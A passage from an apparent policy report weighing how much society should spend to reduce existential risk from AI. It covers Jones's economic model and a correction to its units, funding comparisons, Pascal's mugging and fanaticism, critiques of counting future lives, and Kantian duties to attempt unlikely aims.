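Shulman and Thornley assess whether one programme is worth its price, while Stanford University economist Charles Jones tries to find the best total amount to spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with a rough calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. That is more than the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything it produces divided by its population, which is about $85,000. If the danger arrives within twenty years, Americans could reasonably pay about 5% of GDP a year to eliminate it.

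That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually pay depends on how much risk the money removes, so Jones built a model of the choice. An average person has an income for ten years and divides it between consumption and safety. At the end of the ten years, an AI catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Spending more on safety means consuming less now in return for a better chance of living out the rest of one's life. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar given up in consumption buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. Jones writes this condition as

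s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* is the share of income that goes to safety.
- *η* (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- *δ* (delta) is the risk that remains.
- *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, as a multiple of what the person consumes.

The first two depend on how risk responds to money. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% if society does nothing, and spending can remove at most half of that, or 0.5 percentage points. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remains, lowering the total to about 0.63%.

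Jones values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. He reduces this multiple to about 120, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. He also assumes that an extra dollar matters more as people become poorer, and would be worth four times as much if consumption fell by half. His baseline gives no weight to future generations.

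With these numbers, the best share is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, and the risk falls to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
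| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation of the same size counts too | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the share of GDP that a society should spend, because the society then gets most of the available safety for less money. This happens when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk.

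Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from ranges he chose, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best level was zero in 12.8% of the simulations.

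These percentages describe Jones's ranges and are not the probability that spending is justified. The average is also not quite the amount a legislator should spend, because each simulation finds the best budget for a society that knows its own risk and how well its spending works. A real society has to choose one budget without knowing either.

### When the best amount is zero

In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero because even the first dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model the first dollar is the most productive, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. His approximate test is to multiply three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years before the danger arrives, and the amount society would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If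 the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero.

In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the initial risk were 0.1%, which would give 0.3.

Jones assumes that spending is certain to work to some degree. People who expect an effort to fail doubt exactly this, and their doubt is easy to add to the model. Let *q* be the chance that safety spending works as Jones describes, and suppose that otherwise it achieves nothing. Every benefit is then multiplied by *q*, while the cost stays the same. (This *q* is higher than the chance of success, because even spending that works removes only part of the risk.)

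Jones did not calculate the lowest *q* at which spending is worthwhile, but it follows from his equations. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about $4.20 of safety, or $3 by his approximation, so *q* must be at least about one in four, or one in three by the approximation. If the initial risk is 10%, the first dollar buys ten times as much and the minimum falls to about one in forty. On these figures, a society facing a 10% risk should spend money on safety even if it is 95% sure that the money will achieve nothing.

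### Counting the cost of all ten years

The baseline result implies spending more than the reduction in risk is worth. With GDP of $85,000 per person, 15.8% is about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. This spending lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000, so nobody who accepts these values should pay $134,000 for it.

The error is in the units. The share *s* refers to ten years of income, but Jones measures the value of life, *v*, against a single year's consumption. His equation therefore compares the safety bought by ten years of spending with the sacrifice of one year. Measuring both over ten years makes *v* a tenth as large. The first dollar spent in the baseline then buys safety worth about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero even if the spending is certain to work.

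Because the correction divides the benefit by ten, each of Jones's results for a ten-year horizon still holds for a risk ten times as large. The next table gives the best share when spending is certain to work and the lowest *q* at which any spending is worthwhile. Only the 15.8% in the first row is Jones's figure.

| Initial risk | Best share, Jones's equation | Lowest *q*, Jones's equation | Best share, corrected | Lowest *q*, corrected |
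|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 1 in 4 | 0% | Never worthwhile |
| 5% | 33% | 1 in 21 | 8% | 1 in 2 |
| 10% | 40% | 1 in 42 | 16% | 1 in 4 |

The corrected figures are the ones to use, and they make the case for spending much weaker. With Jones's other assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. In most of his 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend would be zero, since none of them had a risk above 2%.

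Someone who accepts the higher estimates of the danger can still justify a large budget. At a 5% risk within ten years, the best budget is 8% of GDP, more than twice what the United States spends on defence. The survey median of 5% does not directly support that budget, because the researchers were estimating the risk over a century or an unlimited period. Under this model, a legislator who accepts a 5% risk within ten years but thinks safety spending has only a one-in-three chance of working should not support any.

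Both versions can support trying when success is unlikely, but for any given risk and cost, the effort is not worthwhile below a certain chance of success. Cost-benefit reasoning therefore cannot support the claim that society must try whatever the odds.

Other economists have reached results similar to Jones's original one. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing the technology at all.

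### How much safety money can buy

The corrected model implies no spending at a 1% risk, while Shulman and Thornley find that their $400 billion programme passes a cost-benefit test at a combined risk of 1.85%. Both analyses value lives in much the same way, so the difference comes mainly from what they assume money can achieve. On Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 22,000. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 1 in 1,000, although they spread the money over three dangers. Jones picked round numbers and varied them, and Shulman and Thornley appealed to plausibility, so neither figure comes from evidence about AI.

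How quickly the returns to spending diminish matters as much as how large they are. Jones assumes that they diminish smoothly, at a rate set by what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. But nobody proposes to spend that much, and a few cheap measures might achieve a large part of the possible reduction in risk. If testing dangerous systems before release cost $5 billion and cut a 1% risk by a fiftieth, that reduction of 0.02 percentage points would be worth about $130 billion on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. A small budget would then be an excellent investment, even though the optimal budget in the corrected model is zero.

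The curve could also start out flat. If safety research is useless until someone has solved the whole problem, only a large budget has a chance of working. A legislator who believes this should not treat a modest programme as a safe compromise, since it might cost billions and achieve nothing.

A government can also approve money much faster than a field can use it well. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* describes a long-running dispute about whether AI safety lacks money or people. More money can pay for training researchers, but the benefit comes years later, and experienced mentors are especially scarce. If it takes four years to produce capable researchers, the same budget will achieve much less if a dangerous system arrives in five years than if it arrives in twenty.

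Spending could even increase the danger. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because people who try to reduce AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse. Jones's model excludes this possibility, but *q* can include it. If spending has a 30% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm, the net figure is 20%. At a 10% risk, the corrected limit is about 24%, so the budget is no longer worthwhile once the possibility of harm is counted.

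It is also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops. Jones treats safety as something society can buy without changing AI's development. That assumption fits research better than a pause, whose main drawback would be delaying the benefits of AI.

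Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that nobody really knows the probabilities, and that a cautious society might plan for the worst plausible ones. That would mean assuming both that the risk is high, which seems to favour spending, and that the spending will achieve nothing, which weakens the case for it.

### Covid and asteroids as benchmarks

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to show that such large sums are not absurd. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

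The comparison is loose, as Jones partly admits. The pandemic was short, and he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Much of the loss came from people who stayed at home for their own protection. Covid was already killing people, so everyone could see the danger and knew what to do about it.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, points out another difference between Covid and AI risk. People who stayed home during the pandemic got most of the protection themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing. What Americans spent to protect themselves from Covid is therefore a poor guide to what they would spend on a benefit shared with the whole world.

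Chevalier, an economist, suggests defence against asteroids as a closer comparison. The United States has spent about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, to find dangerous asteroids and learn how to deflect them. In 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the danger and so lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by about 1 in 80,000. For a population of 340 million, that spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

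The asteroid budget shows how little a government may be willing to pay, even for a popular programme. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The low figure may still be wrong. If a life is worth $7.5 million, the asteroid programme was worth about ten times its cost, and the government may have spent too little. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but the asteroid budget suggests that a sound calculation may not persuade anyone to pay.

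Climate policy is a more encouraging precedent. Lashkari estimates that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on it, so a rich democracy can spend about 1% of its income on a shared long-term danger. However, climate trends are easier to predict than trends in AI, and the damage is easier to describe.

### What the world spends now

Spending on AI safety is far below the totals in these models. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 survey of the field's main donors, lists grants of about $0.55 billion in 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion in 2026, with more than half of the 2026 money expected to come from Coefficient Giving. These figures are best guesses that count some grants twice and leave out spending by governments and AI companies. Spending has still grown greatly since 2017, when all AI safety spending came to about $9 million, according to an estimate quoted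 in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

Investment in AI itself is hundreds of times larger. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies will spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, mostly for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. That is about $2.3 billion a day, which is more than the listed donors expect to give in a year.

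This contrast does not prove that safety needs more money, because companies build data centres expecting to sell what they produce, and some safety research needs few computers. It is more useful to compare what society spends on safety with what that spending can achieve.

Jones told Stanford's business school that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). He recommended at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, he called a third of that, about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. These recommendations rest partly on the model with the error in its units, so they are worth checking by Shulman and Thornley's method.

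| Yearly spending for ten years | Total | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.0015 points (1 world in 65,000) |
| $1.8 billion | $18 billion | 0.003 points (1 world in 36,000) |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.15 points (1 world in 650) |
| $310 billion | $3.1 trillion | 0.48 points (1 world in 210) |

Donors already expect to give more in 2026 than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. Anyone arguing for much larger budgets has to show what the additional money would do. If the danger from AI is about 1% per decade, as Ord's estimate implies, a budget of $100 billion a year would have to remove about 15% of the danger to break even, and $310 billion (1% of GDP) would have to remove almost half. If the danger is 5%, the $310 billion would have to remove only about a tenth. Spending $18 billion a year, ten times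 today's level, would break even if it removed about 3% of a 1% danger. Legislators could support a tenfold increase with moderate estimates of both the danger and the effectiveness of research, but spending 1% of GDP requires a high estimate of at least one of them.

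## Checking whether the argument depends on tiny probabilities

On cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI research is worth funding if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Many people will find that suspicious. If a 1 in 65,000 chance is enough when several billion lives are at stake, then a one in a billion chance would be enough if the possible loss were larger, and imagining a large enough loss could justify any amount of spending, however small the chance of success. That looks absurd, and some critics think the case for acting on AI rests on this kind of reasoning.

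### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The oldest example comes from Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, who argued that a person unsure about God should live as a believer. If God exists, the believer gains eternal happiness, and if not, the believer has lost little. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief is the better bet however unlikely God is to exist. The same calculation supports every other religion that promises eternal happiness, which is one reason few people trust it.

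Very large finite numbers cause similar trouble. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to come back tomorrow with ten times its contents. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of that and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, which would be a good bet at the same odds, but Pascal says he finds the bigger promise much harder to believe.

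So the mugger changes his approach. He claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. By his own figures, he would give up one happy day for an average of 100, so he hands over the wallet.

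Pascal could keep refusing the mugger as long as he lowered his probability that the mugger would deliver whenever the promise grew. Once he gave a single probability for promises of every size, the mugger could pick a number big enough to persuade him.

### Where the AI argument resembles a mugging

The usual argument about AI differs from this in two ways. First, the stakes have a limit. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would kill about 8 billion people, and a campaigner can't raise that number to persuade a doubtful listener. Second, the probability is far from tiny. Bengio answers the comparison with Pascal's wager by citing AI researchers' median estimate. "Probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory," he writes, and he adds that a loss need not be infinite to be unacceptable. Even the superforecasters' much lower figure of 0.38% is about 1 in 260.

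Bengio's reply shows that the danger deserves attention, but not that a particular effort is worth making. An effort can have only a tiny chance of making the difference even when the danger is large. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and a petition has a one-in-a-million chance of averting it, the petition has a 1 in 20 million chance of making the difference. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, the figure would still be only 1 in 2 million. We can't answer this stronger form of the objection with a survey about the size of the danger.

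Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how concern about extinction can lead to a mugging. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also makes the only vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy him a pint. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and the pint a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it if it is, so the pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives on average. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but this only reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, and he buys the pint.

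The stranger then warns him that every act carries some tiny risk to humanity. Driving to one shop instead of another might make him hit an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant answers that people can invent such stories about either shop, so the risks cancel out. The stranger replies that they would have to cancel exactly, and that there is no reason to think they do.

A serious AI proposal differs from the pint because people have evidence about how it would work. Testers can find a dangerous ability in a system before its release, and a regulator can then block the release. Critics can examine each step and dispute its odds, as with the licensing treaty considered earlier. A proposal resembles the pint if its supporters can't explain how it would help and answer every doubt by pointing to the billions of lives at stake.

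### One person's chance and a whole society's

Tiny probabilities also appear simply because many people share the work. If a million people each give $1,000 to an effort that lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and each contribution helps equally, then each contribution lowers the risk by one in 100 million.

| | One contributor alone | All million together |
|---|---|---|
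| Cost | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Chance of making the difference | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| Average number of lives saved | 80 | 80 million |
| Value of the added safety to each contributor, at $10 million per life | 10 cents | $100,000 |

Both columns describe the same effort. The full $1 billion buys a 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction, which is a remarkable return. A contributor who looks only at the first column might still feel tricked, since their $1,000 will almost certainly achieve nothing. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting in an election. One vote hardly ever decides the result, yet few people think that voters are being tricked.

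The last row shows why governments have to be involved. A selfish person would not give $1,000 for ten cents' worth of safety, but should gladly vote for a tax that takes $1,000 from each of the million people, because everyone then gets safety worth $100,000. Shulman and Thornley make the general point that many people have an interest in a safer world, but few have a self-interested reason to work for one. Politicians have the same problem, since they would bear the burden of raising the subject and share the benefit with everybody.

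The comparison with ordinary public safety holds only in part, because an effort against extinction remains unreliable even at large scale. Road crashes kill about 41,000 Americans a year, so a rule that prevented a tenth of those deaths would lower each person's yearly risk by only about 1 in 80,000. Across the whole country, however, it would save about 4,100 lives a year, and officials could count them. In the extinction case, pooling the contributions of all million people raises the chance of making a difference from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, which still leaves a 99% chance that the effort makes no difference. Society still has to decide whether to pay for an effort with those odds.

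Judging many measures together can also hide waste. If nine of a programme's ten parts do all the good, the tenth is useless even though the programme has a fair chance of working. A legislator should therefore judge the chance of success for society as a whole, but also ask how much each measure adds to it.

### What to do about really tiny chances

Some efforts might have only a tiny chance of helping even if a whole society supported them. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and every known position has an unpleasant consequence.

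Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain the difficulty with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%. That seems an excellent trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability to 99.9% of its previous value. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for a number of years equal to 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

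Each trade looked good, but the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three implications. The first, which they call recklessness, is that the whole series is worth taking. The second, which they call timidity, is that at least one trade should be rejected, however much the prize grows and however little the chance falls. The third is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Few people want to accept the third, so most of the debate is about the first two.

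Recklessness is close to what other philosophers call *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a moderate good that is certain. Wilkinson accepts this view in *In defence of fanaticism*. His example is a donor with $2,000, who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics that might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Funding the physics has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition. But he doubts that people have good intuitions about small chances, and cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

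His main argument is that the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has a ceiling, so that extra happy lives count for less and less as the total approaches it. The worth of helping people today would then depend on how close the world already is to the ceiling, which depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas add an example with two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings 10 billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10 billion years is already very near the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years and the first gamble is better, which is hard to believe.

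Another option is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this, partly because people live only once. Someone who could take a long-shot bet millions of times would eventually win, but nobody lives long enough to do that, so a person who cares how their life actually goes has reason to decline. Wilkinson thinks this argument is reasonable for private choices but weaker for moral ones, because many people make decisions that affect the world, and if they all follow expected value, some of the long shots will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also recommends considering the whole series of decisions, and argues that all but the most cautious people would then want to follow expected value throughout. Extinction is a difficult case for both Wilkinson and Zhao, because a society that goes extinct can't make any further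 decisions.

Ignoring every probability below some threshold also causes problems. In a lottery with a million different prizes, each result has a one-in-a-million chance, so a person who ignored chances that small would ignore the whole lottery. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that supporters of thresholds have no satisfactory way to separate such cases from muggings. Beckstead and Thomas describe a repaired version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. Even under that version, if the chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives were just below the threshold, it would be no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one.

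Fanatics face problems too. According to Beckstead and Thomas, anyone who is reckless about finite prizes must also prefer the slightest chance of an infinite prize to any finite good, which is the reasoning behind Pascal's wager. Recklessness also implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. Imagine a game with a 1/2 chance of 2 happy years, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one year to the average, so the average is infinite, and a reckless player should want to give up whatever they win to play again.

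Legislators don't have to resolve this dispute before they vote on AI. Most of the disagreement concerns chances like one in a trillion, and the better proposals have a much higher chance of success. Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, an 18th-century French naturalist, proposed one of the strictest thresholds, treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible. A 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction is well above that threshold. The research programme that only just breaks even, at 1 in 65,000, is below it, so a follower of Buffon would want evidence that the research has a higher chance of success.

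### Counting everyone who might live

The limit of 8 billion lives disappears once people who don't yet exist count too. Many advocates of reducing extinction risk count them, because extinction would prevent all future generations from living. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10 quadrillion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

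The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that this calculation is badly misleading. Humanity has to survive ten million centuries to reach the end of Bostrom's billion years, and could die out in any of them. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires an extremely low risk in each century, under two in a million if the risk is constant. Yet many people who make these arguments put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's tiny reduction in the total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

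Thorstad's second objection is that preventing one catastrophe leaves the risk of others. Suppose the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive about four more centuries on average. Removing the whole risk for the present century would raise the average to five, a gain of one century's worth of people. That benefit is very large, but it is about the same size as the benefit to people alive now and far smaller than 10 quadrillion lives. A high estimate of danger normally strengthens the case for action, but if the danger stays high, it also shortens the future that the action is meant to protect.

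Thorstad tests this on a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth. On the most favourable assumptions, the original estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When he includes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50. When he also assumes that the programme helps only in the present century, it rises to $250, which is more than the roughly $100 the best global health charities need to save a year of life. His third objection is that standard population models allow for a long decline, so the future may hold far fewer people than these calculations assume.

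*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that these points matter but argues that they are too small to change the conclusion. Advanced technology might one day bring the risk of extinction close to zero and keep it there. If there is a 10% chance that this is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would last long enough to achieve it, Thorstad's corrections divide the value of preventing extinction by only about 100. Some estimates of the number of future people have more than 50 digits, and dividing them by 100 still leaves an enormous number.

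The reply is right that Thorstad's result depends on the danger staying high. A 1% chance of reaching permanent safety is not tiny, and someone who believes in it has a good reason to give future people considerable weight. But the reply also values a one in 10<sup>20</sup> reduction in risk at 10<sup>28</sup> lives, and argues that any chance of an infinite future is decisive. The mugger argues the same way, since a supporter can respond to any lower odds by imagining a larger future. These calculations are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much to spend, even for someone who cares deeply about future generations.

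### Why voters would reject the result

Shulman and Thornley object to the same calculations on political grounds. The calculations justify more spending on safety, but they also justify extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk. For example, if each of Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives is worth $7 million, a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction is worth more than everything the United States produces in a year.

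A government that acted on such numbers might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology with a slight risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that someone could restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy, because most citizens care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist. They also see moral objections to imposing it on people who reject it.

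Someone can believe that a person born in a thousand years matters as much as a person alive today and still think there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens. But those limits need a separate justification, because the calculation itself doesn't limit what officials may take.

Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and they think it would achieve nearly as much safety. The benefits to people alive today usually justify the best measures, and later measures add less because the earlier ones have already removed some of the danger. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape and cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system had already halved the chance that an escape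 causes extinction, the same laboratories would cut the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

Voters can still choose to help future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to do so, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters designed to help survivors rebuild.

### Which versions of the argument need fanaticism

The cost-benefit version of the argument does not depend on tiny probabilities. It can rely entirely on the lives of people alive today and on chances that most people would take seriously in other decisions. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million can still accept it.

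The long-odds version needs fanaticism only when the chance of success is so small that the benefit to living people can't justify the cost, and supporters have to count trillions of future lives to make up the difference. The licensing treaty in the earlier example would probably fail, but it had about a 1 in 280 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which can justify some expense without fanaticism. A legislator who hears a bill defended by appeal to future lives should ask whether it would still be worth passing for the people alive today.

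Even fanaticism is not enough to support the unconditional version of the argument, which says that society must try whatever the odds. A fanatic believes that for any chance above zero, some prize would be large enough to justify a given cost. The prize in the case of AI may be very large, but unless it is infinite, some chances will be too small to justify that cost. People who defend the unconditional version therefore need a reason that doesn't come from multiplying the odds by the stakes.

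## Duties to try that do not rest on expected value

Most people think that parents owe a child with a usually fatal disease a serious attempt at treatment, and they don't reach that view by multiplying the child's chances by the value of a life. If a whole society can have duties of this kind, it might have a duty to try to prevent an AI catastrophe even when nobody can estimate the odds. Such duties have limits, because parents who spent everything they had on a useless remedy and left their other children hungry would have acted wrongly.

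### What someone can be obliged to attempt

The principle that *ought implies can* holds that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. It seems to count against any duty to do what will probably fail. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version in which people are obliged to do only what they have both the ability and the opportunity to do. A nurse with no vaccine lacks the opportunity to vaccinate anyone, and someone who has the vaccine but can't use a syringe lacks the ability.

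If a government can't prevent an AI catastrophe, it has no duty to prevent one. It may still be able to try, though, and so could have a duty to try. A surgeon whose patient has a 20% chance of surviving an operation can't guarantee survival, so she can't owe it. She can owe the patient a careful operation, and if she performs one, she has done her duty even if the patient dies.

A government could commission a single report, file it away and claim to have tried, but a serious attempt includes the steps that someone who really wanted the result would take. A surgeon who made one incision and then left would not have tried to save her patient. People can disagree about which steps a serious attempt requires, but a minister who passes a measure knowing that it cannot work is not making one.

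Some philosophers reject altogether the principle that "ought" implies "can". They point out that people apologise for breaking promises they had become unable to keep, which makes most sense if the promises still bound them. This dispute matters little here, because nobody has shown that preventing an AI catastrophe is impossible.

### Kant on working for peace

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for pursuing an aim that people may never reach. His essay *On the Common Saying* (1793), often called "Theory and Practice", is partly a reply to Moses Mendelssohn, who believed that humanity as a whole never improves but takes a few steps forward and then slides back twice as fast.

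Kant argued that each generation has a duty to leave the next one better off. History gives reasons to doubt that this will work, but he thought such doubts could not cancel the duty unless someone showed that the effort was certain to fail. He wrote that past failure doesn't justify giving up even a technical project such as balloon flight, which people had first achieved only ten years earlier. It justifies even less giving up a moral aim, which becomes a duty "if only it is not demonstratively impossible".

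Kant applied this to war in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), whose legal part appeared in English as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*. He argued that states ought to have no wars, so they have a duty to seek permanent peace "so long as its impossibility cannot be demonstrated", even if success has no probability at all in theory. The duty doesn't require anyone to believe that peace will come. "We must work for what may perhaps not be realized," he wrote. Martin Wolf could give the same reason for insisting on the attempt to regulate AI, which he expects to fail.

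Kant also wrote, a few pages earlier, that perpetual peace is unachievable, because a union of states large enough to guarantee it would be too large to govern. He avoided a contradiction by saying that the duty is to come closer to peace, which he thought was achievable. A translator's note to Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) explains that the German *zu* in the title can mean "to" or "toward", and that Kant saw peace as something to approach.

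This works well for war, since fewer wars are better even if some continue, but less well for a catastrophe that ends everything. If people keep control of nine dangerous AI systems and lose control of the tenth, the outcome may be no better than if they had controlled none. Progress towards safety therefore has to mean a lower chance of catastrophe or more time before it, not just more safety laws.

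Kant's test is also very easy to pass. Nobody has proved that people can't end poverty, cure every cancer or abolish crime, so all of these become duties. They compete for the same money and attention, and the test gives no way to rank them. It is also unclear what one person should do about such a large duty. In *Duty, nature, right* (2007), the philosopher Katrin Flikschuh argues that the 1793 essay has no conclusive answer to this. Kant expected peace to come less from good intentions than from exhaustion, as wars became so expensive that the people who paid for them would demand a say in whether to fight.

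Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* begins with six rules for states, three of which he thought applied immediately. One of these forbids a state to sign a peace treaty while secretly keeping a reason for the next war. The other rules, such as the gradual abolition of standing armies, allow delay because acting too fast could defeat their purpose, but a state may not postpone them indefinitely. Governments negotiating over AI could divide their obligations in a similar way. They can be honest immediately about what they are building, but they may need years to agree on how to limit it.

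### Aims that are out of reach today

Kant asked only whether an aim was impossible. Political philosophers now ask how *feasible* it is, meaning how likely people are to achieve it if those responsible try. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. They treat this partly as a yes-or-no question and partly as a matter of degree. Logic and the laws of nature rule some things out completely. Laws, economic interests and habits of thought only make things harder, and people can change them.

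Brennan and Southwood discuss the principle that we ought to do only what is feasible. If ending poverty or creating a communist utopia is infeasible, then it is not something we ought to do. They call an action feasible if an agent who tries it has a reasonable probability of success. This seems to threaten the whole case for a large effort against AI risk, since an effort that will probably fail might not count as feasible.

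The chance of success depends on who is trying. If the American and Chinese governments both tried hard to agree on a treaty limiting AI and to keep it, they would have a fair chance. People who predict failure are mostly predicting that one or both governments won't try. But a campaigner with no power over either government may be unable to bring about the same treaty.

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the philosopher David Estlund imagines a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he can't help it because he is too selfish to stop. Nobody accepts this as an excuse, because the man would succeed if he tried and didn't give up. He is very unlikely to try, but that doesn't make him unable to stop.

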